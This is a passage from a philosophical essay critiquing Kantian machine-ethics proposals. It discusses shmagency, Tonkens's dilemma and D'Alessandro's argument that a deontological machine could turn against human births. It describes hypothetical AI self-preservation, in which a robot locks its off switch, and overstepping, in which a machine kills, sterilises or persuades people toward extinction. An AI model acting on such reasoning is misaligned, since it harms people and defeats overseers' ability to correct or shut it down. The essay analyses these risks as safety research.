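Hooker and Kim use step 1 to deal with an old problem about free will. Brain scanners can detect activity a few seconds before someone decides to move a finger, which suggests that brain chemistry has already determined the decision. Hooker and Kim accept that all behaviour has physical causes, but reply that for ethics, it is enough that reasons also explain some of it. This "dual standpoint" theory suits machines well, because it doesn't matter that circuits determine what a machine does. They don't offer a full argument for the theory, and they admit that it may not fully solve the free will problem.

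### Two standards of coherence

Suppose I avoid a bridge where I once had a serious accident. Hooker and Kim say that this is an action if I avoid the bridge because driving over it makes me nervous and I dislike being nervous. My reason is coherent even if the bridge is safe. If I avoid the bridge without a reason in mind, the memory is only a cause of my detour.

This is a low standard, and the watch thief easily meets it, because wanting the watch and expecting to get away with it explain the theft.

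Step 3 relies on a much higher standard, under which reasons are coherent only if they would still hold when everyone acted on them. The thief doesn't meet this higher standard. But step 2 is plausible only on the low standard, so the argument uses "coherent" in two senses and its conclusion doesn't follow.

Hooker and Kim would reply that the thief's reasons contradict themselves, because the thief adopts a policy for everyone that would defeat its own purpose. Even if that is right, contradictory reasons can explain what people do. Suppose I drive to the shop for milk. I know that it is Sunday and that the shop closes on Sundays, but I haven't put the two together. My beliefs imply that I won't get any milk, but I am still driving there because I want milk.

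The conclusion is also hard to accept. If wrongdoing isn't action, a fraud that took a year to plan is no more an action than a hiccup, and it is unclear why anyone should be blamed for it. Hooker and Kim describe ethics as a call to exercise one's capacity for action, so they could blame the fraudster for not exercising it, but on their account that failure isn't an action either.

Even a sound argument would show only that a machine's *actions* are ethical. Hooker and Kim say that people are still agents when they hiccup, because they are capable of action. A robot could also be capable of action and sometimes merely behave, and that behaviour might include setting fire to the kitchen. An owner who wants a safe robot needs to know that this will never happen, which the argument doesn't show.

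### Enoch's objection

A constitutivist theory derives norms from what it takes to be an agent. Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, objects to all such theories. He imagines a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but lacks the feature that supposedly makes agents subject to the norms. A shmagent who is told that they aren't really acting can reply that they are happy without acting.

In *The Shmagency Question*, Silverstein (2015) explains the objection by comparing agency with chess. The aim of chess determines which move is correct, but if the building is about to collapse, I should stop playing and leave. The correct move matters to me only if I have a reason to play. Enoch thinks that the norms of agency likewise have authority over me only if I have a reason to be an agent, and that constitutivists can't supply that reason.

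One reply is that nobody can opt out of agency as they can opt out of chess. Korsgaard says that we are "condemned to choice and action", because choosing not to act is itself something we do. Silverstein finds this unconvincing, because a person can stop being an agent by falling asleep. Taking a sleeping pill requires acting, but leaving an office also requires doing something in it, and that doesn't make the office inescapable.

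Silverstein's own reply depends on who is asking for a reason to be an agent:

- **An agent asks.** Whether to have a general anaesthetic is a question of this kind. The norms of agency can answer it, and their authority survives even if the answer is to stop being an agent for a few hours.
- **A non-agent asks.** Silverstein thinks this question makes no sense, because only beings that can act for reasons can have reasons to act. It is like asking what reasons a squirrel has.

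*Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* similarly argues that the nature of agency can give agents reasons to act even if there is no reason to be an agent.

These replies work best for theories that set a low bar for agency. If shmagents are like squirrels, it is reasonable to say that they can't ask for reasons. But Hooker and Kim set the bar so high that a careful fraudster doesn't count as an agent. Someone who can compare banks, weigh the risk of prison and change the plan when a clerk gets suspicious can certainly ask why it matters whether the fraud counts as an action.

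Hooker and Kim could weaken their requirement for agency. In Silverstein's version of constitutivism, being an agent means being *subject* to a norm, which an agent can still break, as a chess player can make a bad move. On this view the fraud would be a defective action, which is a more natural description of it, but a truly autonomous machine could act unethically.

### Harm without action

Safety depends on how a being will behave, which isn't settled by the dispute between Enoch and his critics over what it has reason to do. If a program emptied 300 pensioners' bank accounts, a philosopher might show that its reasons were incoherent, that it never really acted, and that it had no reason to be a shmagent, but the pensioners would still have lost their money.

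Hooker and Kim say that incoherent machines can threaten us if they are independent of human control, and that laws and technical standards should make sure that independent machines are also truly autonomous. They think requiring a code of ethics would be less effective, because an independent machine could ignore it.

However, a machine could fail to be truly autonomous just as easily as it could ignore a code. To certify that it is truly autonomous, an inspector would have to check whether its reasons satisfy the ethical principles. If it worked faultlessly for ten years and then robbed its owner, the inspector would have to conclude that it hadn't been acting autonomously that day, so no robbery could count as evidence against the claim that truly autonomous machines are ethical.

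### Tonkens's dilemma

Other critics think that Kantian principles are unsuitable for machines. In 2009 Ryan Tonkens argued that building a machine to Kant's specification would itself violate Kant's ethics. White, in *Autonomous Reboot*, sets out the argument as a dilemma. If engineers fail to make a free and rational machine, it will always need human direction. If they succeed, they run into several problems:

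- They have made the machine to serve human purposes, so they are treating a moral agent merely as a means.
- They are asking it to follow rules that don't permit its creation. A machine that took the rules seriously would have to regard its own existence as morally abhorrent.
- A machine with free will can do wrong, but Tonkens thinks the goal of machine ethics is a robot that never does.
- The machine would deserve rights and respect as an equal, which Tonkens assumes machine ethicists don't want to grant.

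White replies that Kant makes conscience central to morality. If engineers build the machine in good conscience and let it live as an end in itself, they needn't violate the categorical imperative, and the machine needn't despise itself. White also revives Laszlo Versenyi's 1974 argument that building such machines might be a duty. For Kant, it doesn't matter whether a moral agent has a human body or a mechanical one, and it is wrong to neglect our talents. If we can create more moral agents, failing to do so would neglect one of those talents.

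I think White is right that making something for a purpose doesn't amount to treating it merely as a means. Farmers may have children partly to get help with the harvest, and still love them and let them choose other careers. But a company that makes care robots would have to let the robots choose other work too, and few companies would invest in a product that could leave the job it was made for. White's reply therefore justifies making Kantian machines in principle, but not the kind that anyone is likely to sell.

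Hooker and Kim avoid the charge of using the machine merely as a means, because their principles don't include the Formula of Humanity. Building a robot can't interfere with its plans, since it has none yet. This defence is rather too easy, and it no longer applies once the robot starts making plans.

The dual standpoint theory offers a better answer to the problem about free will. *What Can A Robot Teach Us about Kantian Ethics?* argues, like Tonkens, that a genuine moral agent must be capable of immoral behaviour, and concludes that we can't morally want such robots. But on the dual standpoint theory, an agent needs only coherent reasons that explain its behaviour, so a machine whose program always led it to act well could be autonomous.

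Versenyi concedes that a perfectly safe moral machine isn't possible even in theory, because it would need almost infinite knowledge of what harms and benefits people. He proposes making machines "morally isomorphic" to human beings, meaning that they would have the same moral structure. That would make them about as safe as we are, which is not very reassuring if they are also much more powerful.

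### Duties without moral agency

According to The Philosophers' Magazine's *Robot Ethics 2.0*, Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves argue that deontology doesn't apply to robots because robots are not really moral agents, so an ethics for robots ought to be consequentialist. Sanwoolu explains that deontology judges agents by their duties, and having duties requires autonomy, responsibility and the capacity for moral motivation, while consequentialism can judge results regardless of what produced them.

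Judging a machine only by its outcomes is attractive if the machine is not a moral agent. If a landslide can bury either one house or five, it is better that it bury one, and nobody thinks the landslide has a duty not to use the family in that house as a means. If a robot is no more a moral agent than a landslide, the best robot surgeon might be one that killed a healthy patient to save five others.

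Talbot and colleagues add that this doesn't make it permissible for humans, who are moral agents, to build such a robot. This is important for Hooker and Kim because, for now, they apply their tests to the designer. A designer who released 1,000 of these surgeons could not rationally deny that they would block some patients' plans. So the non-interference principle forbids the designer to build the robot, whether or not the robot itself has duties.

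Francis and Karhu (2023) argue in *Getting machines to do your dirty work* that it is sometimes permissible to program a machine to do something that would be wrong for a human to do in the same situation. A designer therefore can't settle what a machine should do just by asking what a human ought to do in its place.

Sanwoolu agrees with Talbot and colleagues that AI systems aren't moral agents, but argues that deontological principles can still be useful for guiding them. A mistake can have moral consequences even if no moral agent made it, for example when banking software overpays a customer or a sniffer dog misses a bag of drugs. We don't blame the software or the dog, but we can still judge how well each did its job. Similarly, engineers can place moral constraints on an AI system without holding it morally accountable.

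This answer is convincing about behaviour. A speed limiter keeps a lorry under 90 kilometres an hour even though it cannot care about pedestrians. But accepting the answer means giving up Hooker and Kim's explanation of why a machine should obey ethical principles, which is that it would otherwise be contradicting itself. Sanwoolu's machine follows the principles because its designers chose them, so the designers have to defend the choice.

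It may also be possible to hold autonomous robots accountable. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* proposes "machine guilt", an internal state that would prompt a robot to revise its representations after a mistake. This would make the robot easier to correct, even if it felt nothing.

### A dutiful machine that opposes births

Even a machine that follows moral principles perfectly may be dangerous. D'Alessandro distinguishes moral alignment from safety, which people often confuse. A machine is morally aligned if plausible moral rules guide its behaviour, and safe if it doesn't unduly harm or endanger people. An abusive chatbot that only a few thick-skinned researchers can talk to is safe but not moral. A machine that sacrifices people in experiments to produce the most good overall may be moral by a consequentialist's standards, but it isn't safe.

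Deontology looks safer because it tells agents not to harm people. D'Alessandro argues that this is exactly where the danger lies. Many deontologists accept a harm-benefit asymmetry, which means that the reasons against harming someone are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them. From this he derives an argument against having children:

1. Having a child creates a person who will experience both pains and pleasures.
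2. Causing the pains is a way of harming, and causing the pleasures is a way of benefiting.
3. A harmful act is wrong unless its benefits are dramatically greater than its harms.
4. The benefits of being born aren't dramatically greater than the harms.
5. So it is wrong to have children.

Suppose a life contains 70 units of pleasure and 10 of pain. Most people would call it a very good life. But if pain counts ten times as much as pleasure, the harm comes to 100 and outweighs the benefit. The argument therefore doesn't depend on the claim that most lives are very bad, which is the view of the philosopher David Benatar, the best-known opponent of procreation.

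D'Alessandro reaches the same conclusion by an argument from consent. Many deontologists hold that it is wrong to impose serious harm on people without their consent. Everyone who is born suffers some serious harm, and nobody can consent to it before birth. People who are never born have no rights to violate, so not having children wrongs nobody.

A machine that believed this might simply refuse to help with fertility treatment, or switch itself off. But its owners would probably replace it with a more obliging one, and D'Alessandro describes several ways in which it might go further:

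- **Preventing its own future wrongs.** The machine may expect people to use it, or later versions of it, to settle other galaxies or create digital minds. If its goal is to do as little wrong as possible over time, it might kill or disable about 10¹⁰ people now to avoid helping to create 10²³ or more later.
- **Sterilising people.** If the machine may not do a serious wrong even to prevent a greater one, it might still count painless sterilisation as permissible.
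- **Persuading people.** The machine could argue for extinction. It might need to convince only a small group of leaders, who could persuade or coerce everyone else.
- **Defending itself.** Korsgaard thinks Kantians need special principles for dealing with evil, so that you may lie to a murderer who would otherwise make you a tool of evil. A machine could see people who want its help in creating more human beings in the same light, and regard restraining them as self-defence.

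### What Hooker and Kim's principles would allow

D'Alessandro mentions Hooker and Kim's work as part of the research on giving machines deontological rules, but their principles don't include a harm-benefit asymmetry. The non-interference principle protects plans. Someone who doesn't exist has no plans, so creating a child doesn't interfere with any plan of the child's and doesn't require consent. This feature gave the wrong result for the unconscious patient whom students examined, but here it blocks the argument from consent.

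The principles also require each plan to pass by itself, rather than telling a machine to minimise its violations. A plan to kill ten billion people fails because it would block everything they were going to do, and the machine can't excuse it by pointing to the wrongs it would otherwise commit later.

Sterilisation is harder to rule out. In the 2019 article, a couple's plan to have a child is ethical as long as it passes the generalisation test and doesn't interfere with anyone, and sterilising them would thwart it. In the 2021 version, the plan is protected only if it also passes the utility principle. Quite a few philosophers find Benatar's argument convincing, so it would be hard to say that no machine could rationally believe it. If a machine did, the couple's plan would fail the utility principle and have no more protection from sterilisation than the fishing trip that a robot could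 stop by locking the garage.

Worse, forced sterilisation prevents births and little else, so a machine that accepted Benatar's view that having children is wrong could describe it as coercion that prevents only unethical behaviour, which the interference principle allows. The generalisation test might forbid it on a technicality, because if every such machine sterilised people, nobody fertile would be left to sterilise. But the same technicality forbids giving money to end poverty, and changing the test to allow charity could also allow sterilisation.

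The couple would be safe if the machine could interfere only when it *must* believe that a plan is unethical, or if a plan didn't have to do the most good to be protected. I think this is a strong reason to make both changes, because a machine shouldn't need a settled view on the value of human life to leave people alone.

Persuasion is also a difficult case for these principles. Hooker and Kim count suppressing someone's rational faculties as interference, and lying just because it is convenient fails the generalisation test. But a machine that persuaded everyone to choose extinction through honest and extremely good arguments would violate neither principle. If it persuaded only ten leaders, knowing they would force everyone else to comply, it would be responsible for blocking the others' plans, as the medicine robot is when its report leads the staff to confine a patient.

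D'Alessandro argues that even voluntary extinction could be a catastrophe, because a highly motivated and perhaps superhumanly persuasive machine would have pressured people into choosing it. The utility principle could forbid the machine from applying that pressure, but only if the machine is required to believe that future people's lives would be good overall.

### Resisting the off switch

Self-defence is a problem for Hooker and Kim's account even when the machine's aims are harmless. Suppose a truly autonomous gardening robot plans to water the beans at six o'clock, and its owner reaches for the off switch at five to six. The robot's plan is ethical and the owner's would block it, so the owner's plan is unethical under the non-interference principle. The interference principle then permits the robot to lock the switch, because doing so prevents nothing except the owner's unethical plan.

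Hooker's 2018 draft suggests that a robot may have a duty to accept repairs. This is only a partial answer, because the duty covers a faulty robot but not a perfectly working one whose owner has changed their mind about the beans.

A designer could instead add a condition to every plan, so that the robot plans to water the beans at six unless someone authorised switches it off. Switching it off then doesn't interfere with its plan, just as medical complications don't interfere with the plan of a patient who intended to travel only if there were none. The safeguard works only while the robot keeps the condition. A truly autonomous machine makes its own plans, and the three principles don't require it to include the condition in them.

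### Safety rules and their limits

D'Alessandro doubts that it is easy to make a machine safe by telling it to follow its moral principles except where they conflict with a list of safety rules, such as never killing anyone. A machine whose moral principles imply a duty to oppose births, but whose safety rules forbid it to oppose them, has inconsistent instructions. Absolute rules also have the same problem with small risks as the non-interference test.

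Another solution is to weaken the asymmetry. If pain counts only twice as much as pleasure, the life with 70 units of pleasure and 10 of pain is worth starting, because 70 is more than 20. But D'Alessandro points out that the more equally harms and benefits count, the more the theory looks like consequentialism.

He is a little more hopeful about libertarian deontology, which forbids using or interfering with people without their consent. Of the theories he discusses, it is probably the closest to Hooker and Kim's principles. Creating a child causes harm but doesn't obviously involve *using* the child wrongly. He worries that a theory so protective of personal freedom may make it hard to stop someone engineering a deadly virus in a garage.

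He also considers theories on which the number of victims doesn't matter. Under one version, the agent should toss a coin weighted by the number of people on each side. If the choice were between losing everyone and losing half of humanity, the odds against extinction would be only two to one. Hooker and Kim's tests are no safer here, because they don't rank options that all fail the tests, even if one option kills a single person and another kills everyone.

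### Replies and qualifications

Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill make an argument that is related to some of those against having children, but even stranger. They argue that the usual deontological asymmetries seem to require us to do as little as possible. If I drive to the shops, I delay other drivers by a few seconds, which can change when they conceive and therefore which children are born. I have then helped cause all the pain in those children's lives. If I stay at home, other children will suffer, but I will only have allowed it.

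D'Alessandro endorses Charlotte Unruh's reply that doing harm is no worse than allowing it, other things being equal, when the behaviour doesn't increase anyone's risk of harm beforehand. My trip to the shops changes who will be born without making anyone's prospects worse, so I may go. It is less clear that this reply shows that people may have children, because parents deliberately create a particular person who is certain to suffer sometimes.

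One referee of D'Alessandro's paper asked why a machine should feel responsible for what its later versions do, since a person wouldn't be responsible for a clone's misdeeds. D'Alessandro answers that a modified system might share nearly all of the original's memories and beliefs, which would make it more like the same person after brain surgery than like a clone. If I expected an operation to turn me into a murderer, I would feel some responsibility for preventing the murders.

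D'Alessandro thinks that safety should come first only when the risk of catastrophe is great enough, partly because a safety measure can usually be reversed and extinction can't. He doesn't claim that moral alignment is pointless or that it could never produce a safe machine. We are also unlikely to be certain that a machine is following the right morality, because we would have to be confident that we chose the right rules, that the training worked, that the machine applies the rules correctly, and that its shortcuts are accurate when it can't apply them directly. If we were 90 per cent confident of each, and they were independent, we could be only about 66 per cent confident of all four.

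He worries that a machine might lack the common sense, caution and fear of disapproval that stop people from acting on a moral theory that recommends extinction. He doesn't accuse deontologists of favouring extinction. Most people who found that their moral theory recommended it would conclude that something was wrong with the theory.

The danger depends heavily on what the machine can do. In an online comment, D'Alessandro agrees that designers can reduce many of these risks if the machine is weak, follows only a few rules and has a limited range of actions. Hooker and Kim's medicine robot is like this. Even if it concluded that nobody should have children, it could do very little about it.
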